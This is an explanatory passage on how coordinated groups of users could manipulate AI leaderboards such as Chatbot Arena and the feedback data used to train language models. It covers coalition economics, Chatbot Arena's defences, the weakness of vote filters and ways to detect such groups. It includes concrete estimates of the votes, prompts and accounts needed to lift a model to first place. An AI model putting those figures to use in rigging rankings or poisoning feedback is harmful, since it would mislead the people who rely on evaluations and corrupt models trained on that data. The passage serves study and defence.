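All these results come from simulations or from models the researchers trained or fine-tuned. None of the studies documents a campaign in which users changed a deployed language model through their feedback. Chatbot Arena stated in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign of coordinated song placement in the playlists they studied, which date from 2010 to 2017.

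Hardt and colleagues mention attempts to influence other algorithms. Social media users shared screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform would not promote the originals, and individuals created bots to influence navigation systems. Large groups can also form around a grievance. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that more than 28,000 artists signed a campaign for better treatment by Spotify. That exceeds the number of playlists in the largest coalition in their experiment, although signing a petition takes much less coordination.

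A simple model from Hardt and colleagues explains why such groups may fail to form. Suppose each person who joins gives up c, and people who stay out still receive a fraction γ of the benefit S. Joining is worthwhile only if S exceeds c/(1 − γ). If joiners give up 0.1 and outsiders receive 80 per cent of the benefit, the coalition must already achieve an S above 0.5 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Contributors to a shared AI system may be in this position, because everyone who likes the change benefits from it whether or not they helped.

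Chatbot Arena's defences make coordinated voting harder. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and malicious-user detection, and its developers were adding login and further checks against bots. It also discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. Limits on use slow a group down because the model it is targeting appears in few comparisons, so it must enter many prompts for each useful vote. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took an estimated 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts. If each account could enter 50 prompts a day, a group would need about 137 accounts to finish within 30 days.

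Filtering individual votes is less effective and also discards honest ones. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a vote for the weaker model if the existing scores give the stronger model more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. The target model still rose more than six places. According to those scores, honest visitors would prefer the weaker model in up to 30 per cent of such comparisons, and the rule discards all of those votes. A similar filter on preference data could remove the responses of an honest minority, yet completely miss a coalition acting on a question where opinion is almost evenly split.

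People other than organised voters might also distort a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* recounts a complaint by Singh and others that testing before release and unequal access to data favoured some companies on LMArena, though the extent of the problem is disputed.

The lack of known campaigns is weak evidence that none has taken place, because the effect of a coalition of about √n members on an evenly divided comparison is hard to distinguish from chance in the totals. Developers would be more likely to find the coalition in records of who contributed, which could show, for example, accounts that repeatedly label the same comparisons in the same way.
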